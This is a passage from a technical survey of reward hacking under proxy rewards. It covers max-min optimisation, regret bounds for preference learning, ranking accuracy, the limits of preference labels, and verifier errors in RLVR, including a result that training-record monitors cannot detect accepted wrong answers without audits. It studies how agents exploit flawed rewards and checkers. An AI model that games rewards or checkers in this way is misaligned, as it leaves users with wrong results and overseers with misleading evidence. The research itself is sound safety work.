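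Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for the text that this model would score highest. Using the best example in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02, and the KL divergence would be 13.35 because the chat model was so unlikely to write that text. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

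If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors in that case depend on the true reward, so features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

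Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is valid but not as tight as it could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This is called max-min optimisation. If g is the proxy gain divided by σ_P, the worst-case true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

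r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

A proxy gain of g requires a χ² divergence of at least g², so the difference χ² − g² measures the divergence that does not increase the proxy. Liu and colleagues penalise only this excess, while Laidlaw and colleagues' objective penalises the entire divergence.

In the running example with a uniform base policy, only two rewards, ignoring scaling and added constants, have the required correlation with proxy A. One is the true reward, which is the worse of the two for "always y", so the formula's value equals the actual gain of 2.67. The max-min policy chooses x 47% of the time and y 53% of the time. Its true return is 9.47, which is better than the 9.33 from Laidlaw and colleagues' objective. Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops at this same max-min policy.

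The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low for states and actions that the base policy never visits, so a max-min agent should avoid them. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with ORPO still visited such states and actions because the discriminator had not been trained enough to recognise them. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits.

They compared the two methods in the same five settings. The true returns below come from their own runs, so the base policies differ somewhat from those in the earlier experiment.

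| Setting | Base policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

Max-min training improved on the base policy in all five settings and beat ORPO in two. Some loss under the true reward is expected, since the method optimizes for the worst case across all rewards in the set. Its worst-case returns were better than ORPO's in most comparisons, often by a wide margin.

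Yet the worst-case returns were still poor, at about −268 standard deviations in traffic, −63 in the pandemic, −1.7 for glucose and −1.4 for tomatoes. The base policy scores 0 on this measure, so an agent that had solved the max-min problem would score at least 0. By the method's own criterion, these agents were worse than the policy they started from. They did well under the true reward, but the guarantee does not explain why.

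Liu and colleagues also developed a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. The worst reward is then a list of weights, from which designers can see which features the agent neglects. This version lost much of its advantage when the evaluation used features that the agent had not seen in training.

All these methods need a value for r. If designers believed that proxy A had a correlation of 0.999 instead of 0.98, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would guarantee a gain of at least 3.39 for "always y", but the actual gain is 2.67. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case return. This does not require access to the true reward, but it does not determine the actual correlation either, because a higher r shrinks the set of rewards and can make the worst case look better.

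Alternatively, they suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, estimating r from that sample and using the lower end of the confidence interval. But if the base policy never chooses z, proxy C has a correlation of exactly 1 in every such sample that includes both x and y.

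## Guarantees that hold with high probability or over the course of learning

When a proxy's correlation is estimated from a sample, the resulting guarantee holds with, say, 95% probability over the random choice of sample. In other guarantees, the probability is over the pair of policies being compared, the true reward, the state of the world, or the feedback that people give during training. An agent can be "probably aligned" in one of these senses and not in another.

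### The share of misordered pairs

Skalse and colleagues suggest counting the policies that a proxy misorders, but note that this seems to require assumptions about which policies training encounters. The simplest assumption is that the difference between two policies' visit counts, the second's minus the first's, is equally likely to point in any direction within the polytope. A reward function prefers the second policy if this difference points less than 90 degrees away from the reward's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is θ, then in the plane that contains both, they disagree about two opposite wedges of directions, each θ wide. The share of misordered pairs is therefore 2θ/360°, or θ/180°.

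This gives 5.8% for proxy A, 27.5% for proxy B and 94.5% for proxy C. A proxy at right angles to the true reward misorders half of all pairs. The probability is over pairs of policies, with both rewards fixed, so the result depends on how the pairs are chosen.

| Source of the pairs | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 5.8% | 27.5% | 94.5% |
| All mixtures of x, y and z equally likely | 6.7% | 26.7% | 93.6% |
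| The three options only | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Mixtures of x and y only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second row differs slightly from the first because the line through two random points in a triangle is more often roughly parallel to one of its sides. The last row describes an agent that has already learned to avoid z. Proxy A's reversals there are mild, since the true returns of two such mixtures never differ by more than 1, but each reversal counts as much toward the share as a swap of x and z.

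### Bounds on the loss under an uncertain reward

Calculating the share of misordered pairs requires both rewards. A designer who does not know the true reward can instead treat it as the random quantity. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a policy whose designers have only a few demonstrations of the task. Their method has four steps:

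1. Begin with a uniform prior over rewards and update it on the demonstrations. The model assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and c expresses trust in the demonstrator's skill.
2. Draw many rewards from the updated distribution, called the posterior.
3. For each sampled reward, calculate how much less the policy earns than the best possible policy.
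4. Sort these losses and report one near the top of the list.

The reported figure is an upper estimate of the α-value at risk, a measure from finance. This is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. Suppose an agent always chooses y, and the posterior assigns 90% to the reward (10, 9, 0), 8% to (10, 5, 0) and 2% to (10, 0, 0). The loss per step is then 1, 5 or 10, and the value at risk is 1 for α = 0.9, 5 for α = 0.95 and 10 for α = 0.99. At α = 0.95, it would still be 5 if the loss in the last 2% were 1,000, because value at risk doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst cases, as a possible replacement.

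A second probability, 1 − δ, accounts for the error from sampling a limited number of rewards. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, Brown and Niekum report the 961st smallest loss, rather than the natural estimate of the 950th, to be 95% confident of not underestimating the value at risk. Their formula treats the samples as independent, but their sampling method moves from each reward to a similar one, so the real confidence may be lower. Neither probability measures how often the agent will behave badly. An agent with a 0.95-value at risk of 5 might lose more than 5 at every step if the true reward is among the least probable 5%.

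Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random gridworlds. They fixed the units of reward by scaling the feature weights so that their absolute values summed to 1. At α = 0.95, the average bound was 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The bound exceeded the actual loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.6 with one demonstration, although no policy could lose more than 10 on this scale, and it took 23,146 demonstrations to bring that bound down to 0.94.

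An experiment on a simulated highway shows why it helps to concentrate on likely rewards. The method had to rank three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. The first policy avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Their values at risk were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A bound based on the worst conceivable reward ranked the safe policy last, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes and the bound allowed for a reward that depended mainly on lane choice.

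The gridworld results come from favourable conditions, with optimal demonstrations and true rewards drawn at random from the same set as the prior. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 still gave accurate bounds. At c = 50, the algorithm treated the errors as deliberate choices, and its bounds were often too low. Confidence statements of this kind therefore depend on how well the assumed model fits the demonstrator.

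Alignment tests involve another probability, the chance that the test gives the wrong result. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that passes any policy outside the ε limit with probability at most δ_fpr, the false-positive rate, and fails any policy within the limit with probability at most δ_fnr, the false-negative rate. For a given policy and a fixed list of questions about its actions, the only random element is which actions the policy chooses. If an agent errs 1% of the time, it takes 299 independent checks to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%.

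With a false-positive rate of 5%, more than 5% of the agents that pass can be misaligned. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are misaligned, up to 45 of them may pass alongside the 100 aligned ones, in which case 31% of the agents that pass are misaligned.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, replaces the comparison of an agent with a known true reward by a requirement that people and AI systems come to agree. There are N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Each objective is a function f that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with their own beliefs and private information, exchange messages, and update their expectations of f. They reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement if, for every objective and every pair of agents,

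Pr(|one agent's expectation of f − the other's| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The tolerances ε and δ may differ between objectives. The probability is over the state of the world, which determines what each agent observes. In Nayebi's protocols, the agents first construct a shared prior and then use it to measure this probability.

In the running example, each option's value can be treated as one objective, divided by 20 to keep it between 0 and 1. Suppose the designers expect the true rewards and the agent expects its proxy's rewards. Their largest disagreement is 0.05 for proxy A, 0.4 for proxy B and 1 for proxy C. It would be 0.5 for the doubled true reward, (20, 18, 0), even though that reward ranks every policy correctly. Agreement in this sense therefore depends on the units of reward, as the number-by-number reward error does.

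Nayebi's main results are lower bounds on how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. The parameter ν, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that end with beliefs less than half as far apart as ν | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
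| Protocols that build a shared prior in a prescribed way, with each bit changing likelihoods by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The logarithm appears because communicating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε means distinguishing roughly 1/ε possibilities, which takes about log(1/ε) bits. The second bound is barely stronger than the first, since ν is at most 1 and adding it can at most double the result once ε is one half or less. The third bound grows with the number of states, but its proof also requires a special structure in what the agents initially know.

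With five objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the first bound is about 3,300 bits if the constant factor is 1. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the third is about 50 million bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that designers should agree on a small set of objectives. But the number of bits grows in direct proportion to the number of objectives, M, so moving from five to fifty multiplies it by ten. The formula therefore supports his conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of a complex world needs its own.

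These bounds apply even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also proves that such agents can always reach agreement, after a number of messages of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). For agents that must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, the upper bound on running time is far larger. In one example with two agents and a single objective, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But it is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not show that agreement must take that long.

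A separate lower bound shows that if two agents' beliefs differ only by a small amount ν, concentrated on a rare state, a protocol based on sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. A million samples would miss a one-in-a-million hazard 37% of the time. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, but the theorem only bounds the number of samples needed. It does not show that an agent will seek out the states that the samples missed.

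The definition of agreement also gives little weight to such states. A state with a probability of one in a million can change the overall expectation of f by at most one millionth, so two agents who disagree only about that state can agree on average for any ordinary ε. This is another good reason for Nayebi's practical advice to check the situations that matter most for safety separately, each with its own tolerances, instead of trying to cover all states evenly.

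Agreement also does not ensure a good decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which several agents want to find the right answer together. An answer of all zeros earns slightly more than the others when it is correct, so all the agents favour it from the start and agree permanently, although perfect play would earn them almost the maximum. The paper proves that agreement guarantees a certain level of performance in games of low complexity, but the guarantee weakens as complexity grows.

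### Regret during learning from feedback

The remaining type of guarantee concerns the whole course of learning. The agent may start with a bad proxy, as long as feedback corrects it before the total loss becomes too large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a human-written proxy. In each round, people compare the behaviour of two policies, and the algorithm refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

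The algorithm compares the best policy for the corrected proxy with a trusted reference policy if both could still be optimal given the answers so far and the comparison is nearly as informative as the best one available. Otherwise, it compares the two potentially optimal policies that differ most in ways the answers have not yet settled. Without these conditions, the algorithm might keep returning to a poor reference policy and lose the same amount each time.

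With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The probability is over the behaviour that the algorithm samples and the answers that people give, while the true reward is fixed. If the total were 50√T, it would be 500 after 100 rounds and 5,000 after 10,000, so the average loss per round would fall from 5 to 0.5. The theorem makes these assumptions:

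- The true return is a weighted sum of known features of the behaviour, and both the features and the weights have known limits.
- People's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one behaviour depends on its lead in true return. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.
- The algorithm knows the transition rule. A second theorem drops this assumption at the cost of extra terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

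The constant in front of √T can be very large. It includes a factor κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible differences in return. If returns can differ by as much as 10, κ is about 22,000, because answers about differences that large give almost no information about their exact size.

In experiments with traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulations, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. These experiments used a simpler version without the exploration rule, so the regret theorem does not cover them. Another theorem shows that, under strong assumptions that include error-free answers, the policy this version learns is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. That theorem does not limit the losses before then.

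Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that one kind of total regret stays below a fixed number however long learning continues. The proof applies to a language model that answers single prompts. In each round, the current policy generates two or more responses, a person picks one, and the algorithm refits the reward to all choices so far. The next policy maximises the fitted reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base policy. The method is called "greedy" because it always uses the current reward estimate and never explores deliberately.

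The proof requires that, for every prompt, the best response leads all others by at least some fixed margin. This must hold for every reward that the algorithm might fit, and the true reward must be one of them. The set of these rewards must also be compact, so that a finite number of them can approximate the rest. A reward that ranks a wrong response first then fits the choices measurably worse than the true one, and the chance that the algorithm still selects it falls exponentially with the number of rounds. If the chance of a wrong pick after t rounds were e^(−0.1t), the expected number of wrong picks over infinitely many rounds would be about 9.5.

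Kang's bound limits the total, averaged over prompts, sampled responses and people's choices, and it holds for every true reward in the set. As with the √T result, the constant can be very large. For rewards between −1 and 1 and two responses per round, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the constant by roughly 3,000 or more, because the policy then samples some informative responses much less often.

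The margin is a strong condition because a set of candidates can fail it even when the true reward meets it. In the running example, a set that contains the true reward (10, 9, 0), proxy A (9, 10, 0) and everything between them also contains (9.5, 9.5, 0), where x and y tie, so the set has no margin. Ordinary linear models and neural networks can usually represent such ties. Kang acknowledges that the paper's simulation used a true reward with a margin but a set of candidates without one. The loss from the top-ranked response still fell almost to zero well before the 100th round, which suggests that the result may hold under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes.

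Kang's regret also counts only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not the responses that people see during learning. With λ = 2 and an equal mixture of x, y and z as the base policy, an agent that has learned the true reward perfectly still averages only 9.58 per step, so it loses about 420 in true return over 1,000 rounds. Kang's measure records no regret for those rounds because the top-ranked response is x. The measure suits a developer who will later deploy only the top-ranked response, but it doesn't limit the harm done while collecting feedback.

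Both regret theorems assume that people's answers reflect the true reward, apart from random error. If a habit of favouring y makes people answer as though the reward were (10, 11, 0), more feedback only gives the algorithm more evidence for that reward. An agent that maximises that reward always chooses y and loses 1 in every round, so its true regret grows in proportion to T.

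## What can be measured when the true reward is unknown

The running example includes a table of true rewards. Designers of a system that answers questions or writes code have no such table, so they compare the proxy with a stand-in, a source they trust more than the proxy but that still captures only part of what people want. Their choice of stand-in limits which criteria they can check.

### Stand-ins for the true reward

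Preference labels come from people who compare two responses to the same prompt, so they give the order of the responses but not the size of the difference. A "gold" reward model assigns a number to any response, so researchers can calculate regret, distances and correlations as if they had the true reward, but flaws in the gold model affect all the results. A programmatic checker, such as a set of tests for code, accepts or rejects each response. Developers often use the same checker as the training reward, and evaluating with it then cannot reveal its errors. Experts can score individual responses, which gives the most direct evidence, though only about the responses they score.

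| Stand-in | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | The order of single responses to the same prompt | Sizes of differences and trade-offs between prompts |
| Gold reward model | Every criterion, relative to the gold model | Whether the gold model agrees with people |
| Programmatic checker | The share of a policy's responses that pass | Errors among the responses that pass |
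| Expert scores | A policy's true return, estimated from a sample of its responses | Responses outside the sample |

Estimating a STARC distance or a correlation requires numerical rewards, so preference labels alone are not enough for either.

### Ranking accuracy

The usual score for a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs that it puts in the right order. Like unhackability, this measure is based on order, but it compares single responses rather than policies, which are probability distributions over responses. Ranking accuracy can also be high when the model misorders some pairs, while a single misordered pair of policies is enough to violate unhackability.

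In the running example, proxy A ranks two of the three pairs correctly, proxy B all three and proxy C one. Proxy B therefore has 100% accuracy, although it ranks some mixtures of the options incorrectly.

A proxy's accuracy over all pairs of responses sets no useful limit on the regret from maximising it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses, and a proxy ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so the accuracy is 99.8%, but an agent that maximises the proxy always gives the worst response. A proxy that puts the best response first and the other 999 in reverse order has an accuracy of 0.2%, but an agent that maximises it always gives the best response.

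How well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts results depends on how the model is used. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by accuracy and by the results of PPO training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for its own benchmark and at most 0.14 for two others. One likely reason for these weak correlations is that reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses unlike those in the benchmark.

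Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects the speed of training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound rises tenfold.

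For example, the true reward and proxy B are both perfectly accurate, but when rescaled to run from −1 to 1, they become (1, 0.8, −1) and (1, −0.8, −1). For a policy that chooses x and y equally often, the variance is 0.01 under the true reward and 0.81 under proxy B. The policy's preference for x over y initially grows nine times as fast under proxy B, because the gap between their rewards is nine times as large.

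Razin and colleagues prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true return arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. The speed of training depends partly on how much the reward varies across the policy's outputs, so a reward model that improves one language model quickly may improve another slowly.

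### Errors that help training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which errors matter during gradient training. In the simplest version of their model, each response has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the response more likely. Training changes the score of response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of y and r(y) is its proxy reward. A response gains ground quickly only if it is already common and its reward is above average. This leads to the following classes of error.

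| Error in the proxy | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful | The agent may learn to give the bad response |
| A bad response that is more common than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful | Training can stall at the bad response |
| A response gets a wrong reward that is below the initial average | Usually benign | The response does not attract probability |
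| A very rare response gets a wrong reward | Benign | The response barely affects training |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial | Training no longer stalls at the mediocre response |

The last class is the surprising one. Suppose the agent in the running example starts by choosing x 1% of the time, y 60% and z 39%. Its average true reward is 5.5. Training on the true reward raises y's score at a rate of 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 and x's score at only 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045. Because y's score rises so much faster, the probability of x falls at first, even though x is the best option. Under the reward (10, 0, 0), which wrongly treats y as worthless, the average reward is 0.1. The score of x then rises and the scores of y and z fall, so the agent moves towards x from the start.

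Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses whose scores change independently. Its guarantee is weaker for the ratio of the two training times, which is at least about p^(−1/13), up to a constant, if the best response starts with probability p. When p is one in a million, p^(−1/13) is only 2.9. If the best and mediocre responses share features, learning one can help with the other, so the mediocre response may not cause a delay.

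A beneficial error speeds up training from a particular starting policy but does not improve the proxy by the other criteria. The reward (10, 0, 0) still misorders some mixtures of the options. If x later became unavailable, this reward would give the agent no reason to prefer y to z.

The claim that errors on rare responses are benign also holds only for a limited time. The theorem limits the total initial probability of wrongly rewarded responses, and this limit shrinks exponentially with training time. With rewards between −1 and 1, responses of unit feature length and a tolerated change of 1% in the policy, the limit is about one in two million for one unit of training time and about one in 50 billion for two. A rare response with the highest proxy reward can therefore still eventually dominate the policy.

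Shang and colleagues used these classes to improve ranking accuracy. Their "harm-aware" version does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average proxy reward. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even harm-aware accuracy is a weak basis for choosing a reward model. In theory, errors on improbable responses should matter little, but giving those responses less weight did not consistently help.

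A second experiment compared proxy rewards with and without partial credit. Each prompt imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response was correct only if it met both. One proxy gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easy one under partial credit, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both proxies tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

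### Why response comparisons cannot identify the best model

Even complete and error-free preference labels may not be enough to choose between models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B makes small improvements on the other two. If the correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, model A is better by 99.6 overall, but model B wins two of the three comparisons.

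The theorem states that no algorithm that sees only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the most preferred model from a set of candidates. The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better response to a different prompt. Two developers can agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are then identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they prefer less.

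The same problem arises in the running example. The true reward and proxy B both rank x above y and y above z, but they differ on whether "always y" is better than an even mixture of x and z. The order of the three options does not show which comparison is right.

The theorem depends on the candidates being limited. If developers could train a model that gave the better response to both prompts, the labels would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that some trade-offs are unavoidable, but a model can also get worse on some examples because it generalises poorly.

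To measure the size of differences, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, though nobody actually paid. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and the labellers reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. To make answers comparable across labellers, the researchers divided each person's answers by that person's standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

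They then changed DPO to fit these amounts and compared the two versions in three experiments:

- **Choosing between two models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred as a whole. The version with amounts selected a preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two versions disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%.
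- **Simulated labels.** A reward model supplied either the size of each difference or only its sign. Training on sizes raised the average reward by 50% more, and 2,000 steps with sizes beat 14,000 steps without them.
- **Human amounts.** Both versions produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When the researchers weighted cases by willingness to pay, the version with amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%. On matters of style it did worse, by 55.6% to 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 3.8%.

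The first experiment is the closest test of the theorem because it measures preferences between whole models. Its result supports the claim that sizes help, but also shows that order alone was enough in most cases.

### What preference strengths reveal

The impossibility theorem assumes that labels contain no mistakes. If people sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the difference in reward is large, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose preferences follow the true reward prefers x to y 73% of the time and y to z 99.99% of the time. For a person who follows proxy B, the two percentages are swapped. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves in general that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information about the reward than noiseless ones.

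The table applies the paper's results to a single choice among x, y and z. It assumes unlimited data and a known noise level.

| Data | Separates the true reward from proxy B? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A person always makes the best choice | No | Everything except which option is best |
| Noiseless comparisons of options | No | The sizes of the differences |
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise | Yes | An added constant |
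| Choices made with the same kind of noise | Yes | An added constant |
| Noiseless choices between gambles | Yes | The unit and an added constant |

Choices between gambles also reveal relative sizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed, so noise is not essential (last row). Comparing sequences can similarly reveal relative sizes. For example, a person who prefers "y twice" to "x, then z" cannot have proxy B as their reward.

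Noise in people's choices is useful only if it varies with how much the choice matters, and Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it does. People would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and would just as reliably prefer a response without dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements the same size. This is a strong objection when developers compare improvements across prompts. Even if Bradley–Terry were correct, large differences would be hard to measure, because people would almost never pick the worse response and real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair.

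Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the amounts people offered did not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker because the model describes how one person's choices between the same two responses vary, and it does not restrict how the sizes of differences vary across pairs.

Disagreement between users is a separate difficulty. Suppose 60% of users value response p at 0.5 and response q at 0, while the other 40% value q at 1 and p at 0. If their choices are fairly consistent, p wins about 60% of comparisons, but q has the higher average value (0.4 against 0.3). If the majority instead valued p at 1 and the minority valued q at 0.5, p would win about as often and would also have the higher average value. A developer who sees one comparison from each user cannot tell these two populations apart.

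Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, with the user's values, which lie between 0 and 1, multiplied by a consistency factor β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, even with unlimited users. At β = 10, for any method, some population gets at most about a fifth of the average value it could have had.

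The usual approach of fitting one reward to everyone and limiting the KL divergence can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Nash learning instead selects a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other permitted policy, and its distortion stays close to the minimum. If all users had the same values, unlimited comparisons would reveal those values and the distortion could fall to 1.

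Developers can also ask people to grade their preferences, for example as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward model together with thresholds that mark where one grade ends and the next begins. The grades are still ordered categories, but the thresholds estimate how large a difference each one represents. On a standard benchmark, this model made 282 ranking errors, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry, and its average margin of error was 0.50 instead of 3.83.

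Ranking accuracy would show the 35% drop in the number of errors but not the 87% drop in their average size. Part of the 87% drop may only reflect smaller scores, because a reward model's units are arbitrary. The new method penalises large thresholds, which also tends to keep its scores small. Dividing each margin by the spread of the model's scores would give a fairer comparison.

### Limits on what data can identify

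A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data, however much data there is. This is harmless if they all imply the same answer to the designer's question. For example, watching someone always choose x is enough to copy that choice, but not to predict which option they would want if x were unavailable.

Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can become a serious problem when the environment changes. Data may determine only an action's average reward over the possible next states, and reward functions that agree on this average in one environment can differ in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if an action's transition probabilities change, its average reward under the learned reward function can take any value. A designer can reduce the ambiguity by collecting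 data in several environments.

Inference from behaviour also depends on the accuracy of the behavioural model it assumes. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect such a model to be completely correct outside very narrow domains. Learning the model from the same behaviour as the reward does not solve the problem, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that this approach always allows degenerate solutions. For example, a person who repeatedly chooses x might want x and choose well, or want to avoid x and choose badly, and the choices alone fit both explanations.

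### Testing for reversals during training

Programmatic checkers seem to avoid many of these difficulties, because they test each response directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies what happens when a checker accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The true return is then p(1 − q). Under idealised gradient training, the path contains a reversal exactly when, at some moment,

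p · (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses become a larger share of those accepted, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses.

The paper illustrates the mechanism with a policy that has one correct response, one wrong but accepted response, and one rejected response. Both accepted responses earn the same reward, but the probability of the more common one rises faster. If the probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, in that order, both q and the probability of a correct response rise. If they are 20%, 60% and 20%, the reward still rises but the probability of a correct response falls, which is a reversal.

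The test requires q, which cannot be determined from the training record. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were wrong. The paper proves that no monitor restricted to this record can reliably detect accepted errors or identify which responses contain them. It also proves that no method that adjusts training using the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without sacrificing correct responses. These are worst-case results, and a developer who knows something else about the task may be able to rule out some possibilities.

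Audits, in which someone checks whether accepted responses are really correct, provide the missing information. Suppose the true return falls from 50% to 45% between two checkpoints. With about 800 audited responses from each checkpoint, the expected difference is twice its standard error. The audits don't need to cover all possible responses, because the criterion concerns only these two policies.

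The paper also uses audits to correct training. The correction pushes the policy away from responses that the audits showed to be wrong, but only in directions that do not slow the rise in acceptance. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

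The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted error that the policy might produce, so it does not apply to the run with a quarter of the audits. The researchers had also first trained the model on a mixture that included the wrong responses, which made those errors common enough for audits to find. Finding rarer errors would require many more audits.

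## Which criterion answers which safety concern

A proxy can be good enough for one use and dangerous for another. An agent that fully optimises Proxy B reaches the best option, but an agent that stops early can do much worse. With Proxy A, both agents do slightly worse than the best option. Designers choosing between the two proxies have to decide which kind of failure worries them more.

### Many small decisions

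Low average regret is enough when no single decision matters much. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then wait for mistakes to appear, collect data on them and retrain the system before the damage adds up.

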